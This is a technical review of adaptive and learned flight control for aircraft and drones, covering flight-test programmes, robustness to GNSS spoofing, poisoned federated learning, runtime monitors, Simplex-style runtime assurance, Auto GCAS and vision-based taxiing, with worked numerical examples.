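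NASA's NF-15B, a modified fighter, flew with a neural network that adjusted the commands of an existing controller. In one set of tests, software held half of the horizontal tail still to simulate a jammed actuator. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) report that adaptation generally improved the pitch response in formation flying, which requires small, precise corrections, but also introduced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll.

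NASA then tried simpler designs on a modified F/A-18. It compared three versions of model reference control, the simplest of which adapted only one parameter each for pitch and roll. The simulated failures included reduced damping and unwanted coupling, in which a pitch command also made the aircraft roll. NASA ran the tests partly to find out whether a very simple adaptive controller could be useful and still go through ordinary flight-qualification tests. A controller with two changing parameters is far easier to check than a neural network with hundreds, and an engineer can see from their values how it has adapted.

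In 2013, the same F/A-18 tested adaptive control for the Space Launch System, NASA's Moon rocket. The design starts with a fixed-gain controller, then raises the gain if the tracking error becomes excessive and lowers it if it detects oscillations at undesirable frequencies. This avoids a central weakness of the MH-96, which pushed the gain towards instability during normal flight. According to NASA, the aircraft copied the rocket's slow pitch response on more than 100 simulated ascents, which included extreme conditions. But a fighter can't reproduce everything that might go wrong in a real launch.

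AirSTAR, another NASA project, used a remotely piloted jet, a 5.5% scale model of an airliner. Its elevators and rudder were divided into segments, so software could disable part of a surface or use it to make the aircraft less stable. The tests included L1 control during and after stalls, when airflow over the wings is hard to predict. The University of Illinois' *Applications in Flight Control* reports that the controller kept the aircraft safe and reduced the pilot's workload despite component failures and large changes in the aircraft's dynamics. This is encouraging, but it is the developers' own summary. A model this small also has faster motions than an airliner, and because it carries no one, testers could take risks that they couldn't take with a full-size aircraft.

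The US Air Force Test Pilot School flew L1 control on a crewed aircraft for the first time in 2015. It used a Calspan-operated Learjet with computers that can make it handle like a different or damaged aircraft. According to the University of Illinois, the plan included 16 configurations, at several levels of severity, representing failures such as weakened controls, a shifted centre of gravity and coupling between axes. Pilots had to capture a target attitude and correct a sideways offset before landing. The team also measured how much extra gain and delay the controller could tolerate.

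*Can I get L1 on?*, by Cotting, Jeffrey and colleagues, explains that the L1 controller received no information about which failure was active and had no separate fault detector. Some configurations were especially prone to pilot-induced oscillation. In one that imitated a lifting body (an aircraft with very small wings or none), the Learjet swung widely in roll and yaw with L1 off. A University of Illinois video shows the pilot asking for L1 so he could carry out the task. This is good evidence that L1 can help with an unannounced change in handling. However, the Learjet's real actuators and structure were undamaged, and the listed failures changed how the aircraft responded but did not falsify its sensor readings.

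*Flight Test Evaluation of a Loss of Control Mitigation System* describes another group's remedy for pilot-induced oscillation. When an oscillation begins, the system reduces the strength of the pilot's commands and signals this through force on the control stick. Three test pilots each flew two sorties with the system and an adaptive controller from earlier tests, on the same type of Calspan Learjet. Guidance software on an autonomous aircraft can cause a similar problem. If it keeps correcting the route while the inner loop is still changing its response, the two may amplify each other's corrections, so slowing the guidance commands during adaptation is a sensible precaution.

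Much of the newer work concerns very small aircraft. *Model-Reference Adaptive Flight Control of a 95-mg Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Aerial Robot* (2026) estimates an unknown force as a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions and adjusts the weights until the robot follows its reference model. *L1-MPPI* (2026) combines L1 control for agile drones with a planner that simulates many command sequences and favours the best ones. *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (2025) lets researchers compare controllers under the same simulated conditions. The insect-scale controller relies on sensors to measure the robot's full state, which is reasonable in a laboratory but not on an aircraft under attack. A useful next test would damage the aircraft and falsify one sensor's readings on the same flight, then measure whether the controller adapts to the damage without also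 adapting to the false readings.

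## Adapting learned flight policies

The adaptive controllers described so far change a few gains in equations that an engineer wrote. Training a neural network adjusts many more numbers, called weights. Even a small network, with nine inputs, three hidden layers of 128 units and three outputs, has about 35,000 of them. Designers can let the aircraft change all the weights in flight or limit it to a much smaller set of numbers.

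| What changes in flight | What engineers can check beforehand | What false readings can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The one policy that will fly | Mislead the current decision |
| The choice among stored policies | Each policy, and each switch between two of them | Bring in the wrong policy |
| A few coefficients on fixed features | Behaviour across the permitted range of coefficients | Push the coefficients to the edge of that range |
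| The network's weights | The starting network and the learning rule | Leave a lasting error in almost any behaviour |

Engineers can check less in each row than in the row above. Five stored policies allow 20 switches from one policy to another, which a team can test one by one. Three coefficients tested at ten values each give 1,000 combinations, which is still manageable in simulation. With 35,000 weights at ten values each, the number of combinations would be about 35,000 digits long.

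The danger from an attacker grows in the same order, because an attacker who controls what a system senses can influence what it learns. A fixed network can work normally again once its inputs are accurate, but one that has learned from false inputs may keep making the same mistake.

### Learning that ends before take-off

The simplest protection is to finish all the learning on the ground. In *Learn-to-Recover* (2020), Fan Fei and colleagues at Purdue University trained a policy to cope with faults and attacks affecting a quadcopter's motors and sensors. The policy ran alongside the ordinary stabilising controller throughout the flight, so the system didn't have to detect or diagnose a problem first. In simulations and real flights, it held the drone's position better than two conventional approaches to fault tolerance. But an always-active policy also affects normal flights, so engineers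 have to show that it doesn't make them less safe.

A more recent method trains a policy against disturbances that grow stronger in stages. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) applied it to a simulated drone that has to reach a destination without coming too close to moving obstacles. The policy receives the positions of the destination and obstacles relative to the drone, and the obstacles' velocities. It sets how strongly the drone heads for the destination and avoids the obstacles, and which way it goes around them.

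The researchers began with a policy trained against an opponent that controlled 10% of every command. They then used projected gradient descent, the step-by-step search also used in image attacks, to alter the drone's observations. They raised the limit on these changes from 2.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.25, and kept the policy from the 4.0 stage for the main tests.

Training also uses a second network, the *critic*, which estimates how much future reward each situation will bring. Suppose the critic values the current situation at 10 points. The drone then loses 1 point for flying too close to an obstacle and reaches a situation the critic values at 12. If future points count for 1% less, the critic should have estimated −1 + 0.99 × 12, or 10.88, so its error is 0.88. At each stage, the method adjusts the critic to keep the distribution of these errors close to that of the previous stage. This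 is meant to stop the policy from losing what it has learned as the disturbances get stronger. However, the comparison ignores which situation produced which error, so large errors could move from harmless situations to dangerous ones without changing the result.

The training did not include GNSS spoofing, so the spoofing tests measured whether resistance to one kind of disturbance carried over to another. When the spoofer shifted the reported position by a constant amount, the curriculum policy reached its destination in 99–100% of missions. The best of the other policies trained for robustness did so in 20–24%. These policies included two trained against interference with their commands, one trained to respond similarly to clean and altered observations, and one trained on several levels of disturbance. A policy with no robustness training did better than these, though much worse than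 the curriculum policy, so training for the wrong disturbance may be worse than no robustness training.

Success here meant arriving within 500 steps, and Panda and colleagues caution that it doesn't measure collisions. A drone could pass dangerously close to an obstacle and still be counted as a success.

A second spoofer made the drone appear further from the nearest obstacle than it was. The false offset grew as the drone approached an obstacle, at a limited rate and to at most 8 metres. Most policies still reached the destination, but the curriculum policy's median flight took up to about 22% fewer steps than that of the best robust rival. It also had the smallest difference between apparent and true clearance from obstacles. The paper interprets this as the policy representing the risk more accurately, which is doubtful because the policy receives only the false position and has no other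 data to correct it. A more likely explanation is that the drone took a path on which the attack was weaker.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The paper gives no success rates without spoofing, so some rival methods may navigate poorly even without it. In a separate test comparing the training stages, the constant offset was only 0.05 units, on a route about 13 units long with a protected radius of 1.5 units around the drone. An error that small should hardly affect a competent policy. If the main test used a similar offset, the rivals' failures probably reflect poor training more than the difficulty of spoofing. The researchers also used spoofing tests to choose the 4.0 stage, so the attack was not completely new to the method.

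Simulations like these can show that one policy does better than another under the same conditions, but not how it would perform against an attacker who studies its weaknesses, because the simulated spoofer follows a fixed rule. They also add the spoofing error directly to the position, without a real receiver, state estimator or detector that might reduce the error or raise an alarm. Panda and colleagues limit their conclusions to their simulated environment and list tests with independently trained policies as future work. Until those tests are done, part of the difference between policies could come from a lucky training run.

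The paper also gives a mathematical limit on how much an unfamiliar attack can reduce performance, provided the critic's errors resemble those from the final training stage. However, one step in the proof assumes that attacks with similar errors must have similar effects on the drone's situation. The standard result shows only that similar situations produce similar errors, and very different situations can produce the same error. The limit is therefore not guaranteed without a further condition. The aircraft also couldn't reliably check the critic's errors during an attack, because the reward depends on the aircraft's true position.

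### Switching between stored policies

An aircraft can also carry several policies and choose among them in flight. One method, *discounted Thompson sampling*, keeps a record of each policy's recent successes and failures. For each policy, the software draws a random success rate that is plausible given that policy's record, then uses the policy with the highest draw. A policy with few trials has a wide range of plausible rates, so the software still tries it occasionally.

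Discounting makes old results count for less. With a discount of 0.8 per trial, a result from ten trials ago has about 11% of the weight of a new one, and a policy's entire record never has more weight than five new trials. The software can therefore change its choice quickly, but a few lucky results may mislead it.

In simulations with several moving obstacles, this method switched among an ordinary policy and four policies trained against opponents that controlled between 10% and 40% of each command. Under calculated changes to the observations, switching raised the average reward by about 50%. It also produced about 5% more conflict-free flights than a policy trained on altered observations, and about 10% more than one trained against an opponent that sometimes took control. In a spoofing test where the position error varied randomly between 0.04 and 0.06 units, switching again earned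 a higher reward. However, the reward combines safety with efficiency, so this result doesn't show that the drone flew more safely.

The policy trained with 30% interference was the most stable at most attack strengths, so using it all the time might have worked nearly as well as switching between policies. The software rated the policies by altering the observations itself and measuring how much the critic's estimates changed. This makes it harder for a spoofer to manipulate the ratings, but the ratings contain no direct information about a real attack.

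Switching rapidly between two flight policies can make an aircraft unstable, even if each policy keeps it stable when used alone. An attacker who can trigger switches may try to cause this instability. Requiring each policy to run for a minimum time reduces the risk, but it also delays the switch away from a poorly chosen one.

### Neural-Fly

A more flexible design keeps the network fixed and adjusts only how the aircraft combines its outputs. Michael O'Connell, Guanya Shi and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology demonstrated this in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022). They trained a network on 12 minutes of flight data to produce a set of features, which are patterns in how air pushes on a moving drone. In simplified form, the controller estimates the force as

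force = *a*₁*φ*₁ + *a*₂*φ*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*φ*ₙ

The network calculates the features *φ* from the drone's motion and doesn't change in flight. The coefficients *a* depend on the wind, and the controller updates them many times a second, using both the difference between the predicted and measured force and the drone's distance from its planned path. It then adjusts its commands to cancel the estimated force.

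In a wind tunnel, the learned controller's average tracking error was about 3 centimetres in still air and 9 centimetres in a wind of 12.1 metres a second. A conventional nonlinear controller had errors of about 11 and 22 centimetres. A method that estimates the outside force from sensor readings without a neural network came much closer to the learned controller in the strongest wind, so only part of the improvement comes from the learned features.

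Neural-Fly is easier to analyse than a controller that changes every weight. The estimated force depends linearly on the coefficients, so engineers can use the kind of stability proof used in classical adaptive control. The update also includes leakage to limit parameter drift. The proof bounds the tracking error as long as the model and measurement errors stay bounded.

Unlike wind, an attacker can choose disturbances that exploit the controller and falsify the measurements from which it learns. In the wind tunnel, an external camera system also gave the drone an accurate position. A false accelerometer reading of 0.5 metres per second squared would look like a steady wind, and a drone that relied on this reading would lean about 3 degrees to resist. The controller could correct the resulting movement if it had an accurate position, but if the position were spoofed too, it might not detect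 any movement.

### Federated meta-learning for visual odometry

Learning can also change a whole navigation network, which helps when an aircraft moves to a city that looks very different from its training images. TAS-S developed such a method for *visual odometry*, the estimation of movement from camera images. It combines *meta-learning*, which trains a network to adapt quickly, with *federated learning*, in which several vehicles train a shared network without pooling their images.

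Meta-learning uses two training loops. The inner loop makes a few small changes to the weights of a copy of the network to suit one environment. The outer loop tests the adapted copies on other images from the same environments, then changes the shared starting weights so that the next copies will adapt better. Suppose the best value for one weight is 2 in one city and 6 in another. A starting value of 4 isn't ideal for either city, but it is only two units from each.

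With federated learning, each vehicle can run the inner loop on its own images. It then sends a server either its changes to the neural network or the information needed to calculate them. The server combines all the vehicles' contributions and returns a new starting network, so one compromised vehicle can affect all the others.

If four vehicles propose changes of 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 to a weight in a shared flight policy, and an attacker proposes −5, the average is about −0.92 but the median is 0.10. Peva Blanchard and colleagues (2017) proved in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* that simple averaging can't withstand even one malicious participant. The median resists a minority of extreme values, but an attacker can still submit values that look normal. Even if the vehicles are honest, the median fails when most of them have learned from the same spoofed signal.

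TAS-S describes its method as robust by design, with an architecture tuned to defend against cyberattacks. These are design aims and don't show how many corrupted updates the method can withstand. The related tests by Yuksek and colleagues used only the KITTI car recordings.

The vehicle also needs a measure of its true movement to check whether its network is improving. If it uses GNSS for this, a spoofer can corrupt the camera navigation meant to serve as a backup. For example, if the false signal shows 11 metres for every 10 flown, the network learns to overestimate distances by 10%, an error of 100 metres after a kilometre without GNSS. During the spoofing, the network's estimate also begins to agree with the false signal, so comparing the two no longer exposes the attack. A network that learns from image consistency or inertial readings avoids this problem but remains exposed to attacks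 on the camera or inertial sensors.

### Limiting what an attacker can teach

One possible protection is to learn slowly. If a coefficient moves 1% of the remaining distance towards a false value each second, it covers about 45% of the way in one minute and 95% in five. This gives a detector more time, but a patient attacker can still succeed. The controller would also adapt too slowly to a sudden failure, because after one second it would have made only 1% of the necessary correction.

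A fixed limit on each coefficient works like the bound on a gain in classical adaptive control, but even a limited error can be dangerous. If the limit lets false data tilt a drone by 5 degrees and nothing else corrects the tilt, the drone can move more than 40 metres in ten seconds, ignoring air resistance. A tighter limit would reduce that distance but leave the drone less able to resist a real wind. Engineers therefore have to test the aircraft with the coefficients at their limits and other sensors failing.

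The aircraft could instead learn only from data that agree with an independent source. This blocks obvious attacks, but a spoofer can defeat the check gradually if the aircraft keeps learning. Suppose the software accepts GNSS when its measured distance is within 1% of the camera's, then trains the camera network to match it. The spoofer can add another 1% after each round. After ten rounds, the camera's distances are about 10% wrong, although no comparison exceeded the threshold. To prevent this, the software should also compare GNSS with a copy of the network that never learns in flight. The software could also hold new data for several minutes before learning from them, and discard them if an alarm follows.

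Strict filtering can reject unfamiliar but genuine data, which are often the most useful for learning. If a camera network's estimates disagree with every other sensor in a new environment, the network may need to adapt to that environment. If the software rejects all such data, the network will learn mainly from conditions it already handles well.

If a policy is trained entirely before flight, a spoofer can't corrupt its learning in the air, but the training data can still be corrupted. In *BadNets* (2017), Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg trained a road-sign network that worked normally on ordinary images but misread stop signs with a particular sticker as speed-limit signs. A normal accuracy test would miss this because its images wouldn't contain the sticker. Engineers need to control where training data come from and record every change to the network. Attackers also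 have plenty of time to search a fixed policy for weaknesses, and the policy can't learn to handle damage that nobody anticipated.

The most defensible design at present is to train the network before flight, freeze its weights, and let the aircraft adjust only a few limited coefficients. Those adjustments should rely on measurements from sensors that a single attack is unlikely to corrupt together. After the aircraft lands, engineers can inspect the new data, update the weights, and test the updated network on recorded attacks and ordinary flights before it flies again.

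## Checking the adapted system while it flies

Safety evidence gathered before a flight can go out of date when the aircraft adapts or its position error grows. For example, a proof that a drone can always stop before a wall may assume a position error of at most 5 metres. If the error reaches 20 metres, the proof is still correct but no longer applies.

During the flight, software can check whether the data obey a stated rule, where the aircraft could be in the next few seconds, and whether a changed neural network still meets its specification. Checking a rule can take less than a millisecond, while proving that a network meets its specification can take hours.

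### Checking rules against the data

*Runtime verification* checks onboard data against a precisely stated property during flight. An engineer might require that if the GNSS and camera positions differ by more than 20 metres for 2 seconds, the state estimator stops using GNSS within 1 second. If the disagreement starts 10 seconds into the flight and continues, the estimator must stop using GNSS by 13 seconds into the flight. The monitor can check this with only a subtraction and a timer, but it can't detect a problem that no stated property covers.

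Amorim and colleagues use this kind of check on the commands a drone receives. They tested the parachute command described earlier and two other attacks that use valid commands. One raises the limit on how fast the drone may pitch. The PX4 autopilot accepts limits of up to 1,800 degrees a second, although a rate of 221 has caused a crash when other settings were high. The other attack sends more waypoints than the ground station announced, which can leave old waypoints in memory and disrupt a later mission.

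The monitor helps only if an attacker can't bypass it. The design therefore runs the networking software and the flight controller in separate compartments on seL4, a small operating-system core mathematically proven to stop one compartment from interfering with another. Even an attacker who controls both the ground station and the drone's network driver has to send commands through the monitor.

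In simulation, the monitor detected all three attacks. It added about 0.25 milliseconds of delay to each message and used 14 megabytes of memory. Separating the software added more delay on PX4, where the total rose from 1.0 to 6.9 milliseconds. A drone flying at 10 metres a second travels only about 7 centimetres in 6.9 milliseconds.

However, the researchers wrote the rules for these attacks, so the test doesn't show how many other attacks the rules would miss. A rule can also be wrong. The paper's example formula for the highest safe pitch rate multiplies three settings. One is zero by default, so on a drone with default settings the formula gives zero and the rule would reject every positive limit. The formula also allows faster pitching as the settings increase, even though the crash happened when two of them were high.

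### Predicting where the aircraft could go

*Reachability analysis* calculates every state the aircraft could reach within a set time. Suppose a drone is flying at 10 metres a second and can speed up or brake at up to 4 metres per second squared. In two seconds it will travel between 12 and 28 metres. If its position estimate could be off by 5 metres in either direction, it could end up anywhere from 7 to 33 metres ahead of its current estimated position.

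If the wall is 35 metres away, the drone can't hit it within those two seconds. But by the end of them it could be 2 metres from the wall and flying at 18 metres a second, too fast to stop. The monitor therefore also has to check that the drone could still avoid a crash from every state it might reach.

The calculation becomes much harder with a full model of the aircraft. A multirotor's state includes at least 12 quantities, three each for position, velocity, angle and rate of rotation. Lancaster University's plan for tracking the boundaries of safe states cites Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method that usually divides the range of each quantity into values that form a grid. With 100 values per quantity, three quantities give a million grid points and twelve give 10²⁴. Engineers can do the calculation before the flight with a simplified model, or use faster methods that enclose the reachable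 states in simple shapes such as boxes. These shapes also contain states the aircraft can't reach, so the monitor may intervene too early.

Combining the two can reduce this caution. In *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2014), Stanley Bak and colleagues combined a safe region calculated in advance with a quick calculation during operation. For an inverted pendulum, a standard test problem in control, the usable region was 227% larger than with an earlier method. An aircraft has far more state variables than a pendulum, so the gain may not carry over.

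### Checking a changed network

When learning changes a network's weights, an earlier proof about the network no longer applies, and a new one can take a long time. In *Reluplex*, Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) checked properties of experimental collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, and some proofs took hours even though each network had only 300 hidden units. Newer tools are much faster on networks of this size, but the networks that process camera images are far larger.

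*Incremental verification* saves time by reusing parts of the old proof. A proof often has to divide the possible inputs into many smaller cases. If the weights have changed only slightly, the same division will probably still work, so the software doesn't have to search for it again. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Shubham Ugare and colleagues (2023) found that the method was 3.8 times faster on average for the collision-avoidance networks and 2.4 times faster for image classifiers.

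At 3.8 times the speed, a one-hour proof would take about 16 minutes. That is useful between flights but far too slow for a controller that changes its weights many times a second. An aircraft could keep flying with the old network until the check on the new one finishes, but this would delay any adaptation it needs urgently.

If the design adapts only a few coefficients and engineers have already verified every permitted combination, the software only has to check in flight that each coefficient is within its limits.

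### Simplex and runtime assurance

A check protects the aircraft only if the software can respond when the check fails. *Runtime assurance* pairs a complex function, such as a learned policy, with a simple monitor and a verified backup. The idea comes from the *Simplex architecture*, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998. Lui Sha described it in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity", according to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*.

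ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269, sets out how the parts work together:

1. The complex function controls the aircraft during normal flight.
2. An *input manager* checks the sensor data before the monitor and backup use them. It rejects impossible values and tests whether different readings are consistent.
3. The monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with a trigger threshold, which lies inside the actual safety limit.
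4. If the aircraft crosses the threshold, the monitor chooses a backup, and a switch passes control to it. The backup must have a command ready at that moment.
5. The backup keeps the aircraft within the safety limit and, if possible, brings it back inside the threshold.
6. The monitor may return control to the complex function once that function is behaving acceptably again. If this never happens, the backup stays in control.

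The gap between the threshold and the safety limit has to cover the whole recovery, including time to detect the problem, choose a backup, start it and move the aircraft. ASTM also restricts the system to conditions where at least one monitor and one backup work. If the only backup is a return to base using GNSS, losing GNSS leaves the aircraft without a backup.

A single threshold can make control switch rapidly back and forth when the measurements are noisy. Designers can prevent this by setting a stricter condition for switching back. For example, the backup could take over when the safety margin reaches zero and hand back control only after the margin has stayed above 5 metres for three seconds. ASTM requires designers to prevent harmful jolts during a switch, but it only recommends that they prevent frequent switching and set an acceptable false-alarm rate, for which it gives no figure.

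According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor, switch and backup need the same level of assurance that the complex function would need without them. One of their examples is an adaptive neural-network controller on an experimental aircraft, with a human safety pilot as the backup. An aircraft without a pilot needs software that can serve as the backup.

### The safe set and a switching distance

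The *safe set* contains the aircraft states from which the backup can still keep the aircraft safe. For a drone approaching a wall, the backup has to stop it in time. The distance it needs is

*vT* + *v*² / (2*a*) + *e*

where *v* is the speed, *T* the reaction time, *a* the braking and *e* the position uncertainty. At 10 metres a second, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 metres per second squared, the drone travels 5 metres before it starts to brake and another 12.5 while braking. It therefore needs 17.5 metres if it knows its position exactly.

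A position uncertainty of 5 metres raises the distance the drone needs to 22.5 metres. If the uncertainty grows to 20 metres after the drone loses GPS, it needs 37.5 metres. A drone 30 metres from the wall would then have left the safe set, even at the same speed and with the same controller. Damage can also increase the distance needed. With an uncertainty of 5 metres but only half the braking, the drone would need 35 metres.

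When its uncertainty grows, the drone can slow down instead of switching to the backup. At about 2.9 metres a second, it needs only 22.5 metres even with an uncertainty of 20 metres.

A *barrier function* turns the safe set into a limit on the controller's commands. Let *h* be the distance to the wall minus the distance the drone needs. The drone is in the safe set when *h* is zero or more, and the controller has to satisfy

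*h*′ ≥ −*αh*

Here *h*′ is the rate at which the margin changes, and *α* is a positive number that the designer chooses. The condition allows the margin to shrink quickly when it is large, more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all when it reaches zero.

With *α* = 1 per second, the drone can keep flying at a steady 10 metres a second while its margin is at least 10 metres. It has to brake at about 0.8 metres per second squared when the margin is 7.5 metres, and at about 3.3 when the margin is zero, which is still within its limit of 4. The software can therefore correct the complex controller's commands gently at first, instead of waiting and then braking fully.

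This guarantee depends on the position, speed, braking and uncertainty values the software uses in the calculation. The uncertainty can grow even while the drone is stationary. If a drone hovers using inertial sensors alone, its margin will eventually fall below zero, so hovering can't be its final backup.

### Monitors that share corrupted sensors

Suppose a spoofer makes the drone appear 20 metres further from the wall than it is, while the monitor still assumes an uncertainty of 5 metres. The monitor triggers the backup when the reported distance is 22.5 metres. The true distance is then only 2.5 metres, and the drone hits the wall. The monitor's rule was correct, but it classified the drone as safe based on a false position.

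With a correct error bound of 20 metres, the monitor would switch at a reported distance of 37.5 metres. The true distance would be 17.5 metres, just enough to stop. But a state estimator that doesn't detect spoofing will keep reporting a small uncertainty, because it treats the false position as accurate. The software therefore needs other evidence to increase the bound, such as a disagreement with another sensor.

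Giving the monitor an independent measurement is safer. A laser rangefinder pointed at the wall can measure the distance without using the drone's position estimate. If the monitor has two position sources, it can use whichever puts the drone closer to danger, after allowing for the error in each. This protects against one source falsely reporting too much room. However, an attacker who controls either source can trigger the backup by making that source report too little room.

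The input manager in ASTM's design can help only if the readings it compares come from more than one source. A spoofed position, speed and direction may agree because one receiver calculated all three. ASSURE's *Best Engineering Practices for Automated Systems* (2025), a report by US universities for the FAA, recommends *watermarking* as a basic defence against false sensor data. The controller adds small, secret variations to its commands and checks whether the sensors show the expected response. Invented or replayed readings will lack this response. A spoofer that tracks the drone's real motion and adds a slow offset may preserve it, so the drone still needs an independent source of position.

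### Auto GCAS on the F-16

The strongest evidence from operational use comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects fighter pilots who are unconscious, disoriented or distracted. In this case, the pilot is the complex function being checked. The system uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital terrain map to predict a collision with the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, it acts only at the last moment, when it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it.

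The system has to time the recovery precisely. A jet diving at 30 degrees and flying at 250 metres a second loses about 210 metres of height during a 5 g pull-up, plus 125 metres for each second it takes to start the pull. If the system began the recovery five seconds too early, it would do so 625 metres higher than necessary, which would make ordinary low-level flying impossible.

The designers therefore put avoiding needless activations ahead of saving the aircraft. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovery, and FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* calls the main requirement "Do No Harm". This order makes sense because pilots may switch off a system that repeatedly interferes. The system made more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in a 2010 test programme, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping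 the warfighter safe*. Engineers later adjusted its path predictions, recovery manoeuvres and height margins, partly to reduce needless activations further.

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), lists 12 pilots and 11 F-16s, probably because its count is older. AFRL also claims the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths caused by flying a working aircraft into the ground. That is the developers' estimate, but the saves are good evidence that an automatic backup can work outside a test. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the service was still expanding and upgrading the system.

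There is less evidence for civil aircraft. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, describe an experimental version for light aircraft that used a commercially available autopilot. The system had few needless activations in 53 flights totaling 61.3 hours. Even with none, a test this short could not rule out a rate of about one every 20 hours.

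The record also contains little about spoofing. As with an airliner's terrain warnings, a false position could make the system pull up over flat ground or fail to pull up for a real mountain. A radar altimeter could help by measuring height above the ground directly, but it can't detect a mountain ahead.

### Perception Simplex for vertical landing

*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapts the Simplex idea to cameras and other sensors on an air taxi. A neural network looks for obstacles, while a simpler program checks for them with a laser scanner under the aircraft. If the network misses an obstacle in the landing path and the simpler program finds it, the aircraft stops and hovers.

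Engineers can calculate how large an obstacle must be for the simpler program to detect it. With laser beams one degree apart, it should always detect a flat-sided obstacle one metre across from up to about 29 metres away. The aircraft must therefore descend slowly enough to stop within that distance.

The air taxi's maximum speed depends on how hard it can brake. An earlier version of the method always assumed the worst case, which for this aircraft meant strong wind, a full load and two failed engines. That left braking of only 1.34 metres per second squared. The new version uses an L1 adaptive controller to estimate the available braking during the descent, and relies on the lowest recent estimate. In the tests, the estimate averaged 4.25 metres per second squared, and a landing from 100 metres took 34.2% less time.

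The simulated aircraft didn't hit anything in four landing scenarios, two of which had an obstacle in its path. The tests left out the neural network and assumed that it had missed every obstacle, so they are evidence that the aircraft can stop, but not that it would avoid stopping unnecessarily when both detectors are running.

The faster descent also brings a new risk. Ignoring computing delay, an aircraft that can brake at 4.25 metres per second squared can fly at about 15.6 metres per second and still stop within a 29-metre detection range. If engine failures suddenly reduced its braking to 1.34 metres per second squared, it would need about 91 metres to stop. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the aircraft is temporarily unsafe in such a case, but consider a collision unlikely because several things would have to go wrong together.

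The design also shows how hard it is to make a monitor fully independent. The laser does not rely on GNSS, but other parts of the safety check may. To detect an obstacle directly below, the software compares the laser's measurement with the expected distance to the landing site, which it calculates from the aircraft's altitude. If the aircraft is 30 metres above the site and a 3-metre obstacle is below it, the laser measures 27 metres. A false altitude reading of 27 metres would match that measurement, and the software would treat the obstacle as clear ground. A false velocity could also make the L1 controller overestimate the available braking.

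### TaxiNet and a runtime guard

Some of the most detailed work on checking a camera-guided aircraft concerns TaxiNet, the network for keeping a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, *p*, in metres, and its heading error, *θ*, in degrees. In one version, the controller then calculates

steering angle = −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*

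If the network gets the sideways distance wrong by 2 metres, the steering angle is wrong by about 1.5 degrees. Whether this matters depends on how the error changes as the aircraft moves, so a proof has to cover the whole loop of camera, network, controller and aircraft.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz and colleagues checked a neural network controller that steers an aircraft along a runway using camera images. They reduced the images to 8 × 16 pixels and trained a second network to generate realistic ones from four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variations in the image. This made the problem small enough for existing verification tools. They proved that the controller would keep the aircraft on the runway and guide it towards the centre, but only for images that the second network could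 generate. Those may not include images with adversarial perturbations or unusual shadows.

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues (2023) calculated the chance that a taxiing aircraft would move more than 8 metres from the centreline. They grouped the aircraft's sideways position into five bands and its heading into three, measured how often the vision network confused one group with another, and used these error rates in a mathematical model. They also added a runtime guard, which rejects the network's output and tries another image if the network's internal activity doesn't match patterns associated with correct answers. The guard reduced the calculated chance of leaving the taxiway.

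The guard can catch a doubtful answer before the aircraft steers. But it gets its information from the same camera and network, so an attacker who knows the patterns could try to produce an image that passes. Like the statistical guarantees for runway detectors, the calculated probabilities hold only for images similar to those used to measure the errors.

A different camera or a position sensor would provide a more independent check. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) proposes using the arrangement in ASTM's standard for a learned component, with monitors that switch to a safe alternative. Darren Cofer and colleagues applied this to a neural network used for taxiing in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020). In their demonstration, several different monitors kept the aircraft safe despite defects in the network. A taxiing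 aircraft has an easier backup than one in flight because it can stop.

### The cost of switching

A backup that is safe in one situation may be dangerous in another. It may also need the very sensor that has failed.

| Backup | What it needs | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | A reliable position throughout the flight | Control over the route, by spoofing the position |
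| Hover | An estimate of movement and enough battery power | A stationary drone that eventually has to land |
| Circle | Attitude, airspeed and clear space | A delay, while the wind carries the aircraft away |
| Land immediately | Height above the ground and a clear site | The aircraft itself, or injuries to people below |
| Open a parachute | Enough height and a suitable speed | An end to the flight at a chosen place |

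A backup needs to do more than keep the aircraft stable. For example, an aircraft that circles at a constant airspeed without correcting for wind will drift 600 metres in one minute in a wind of 10 metres a second. That drift may be harmless over open water but not beside a city or an airport.

False alarms can make even a good backup unacceptable. If each drone in a fleet of 1,000 flies five hours a day, and the monitor triggers one unnecessary landing every 100 flight hours, the fleet would make 50 unnecessary landings a day. Blocking a dangerous command can also do harm in rare cases. Amorim and colleagues point out that a skilled operator might open a parachute against the normal rules to slow a drone before a collision.

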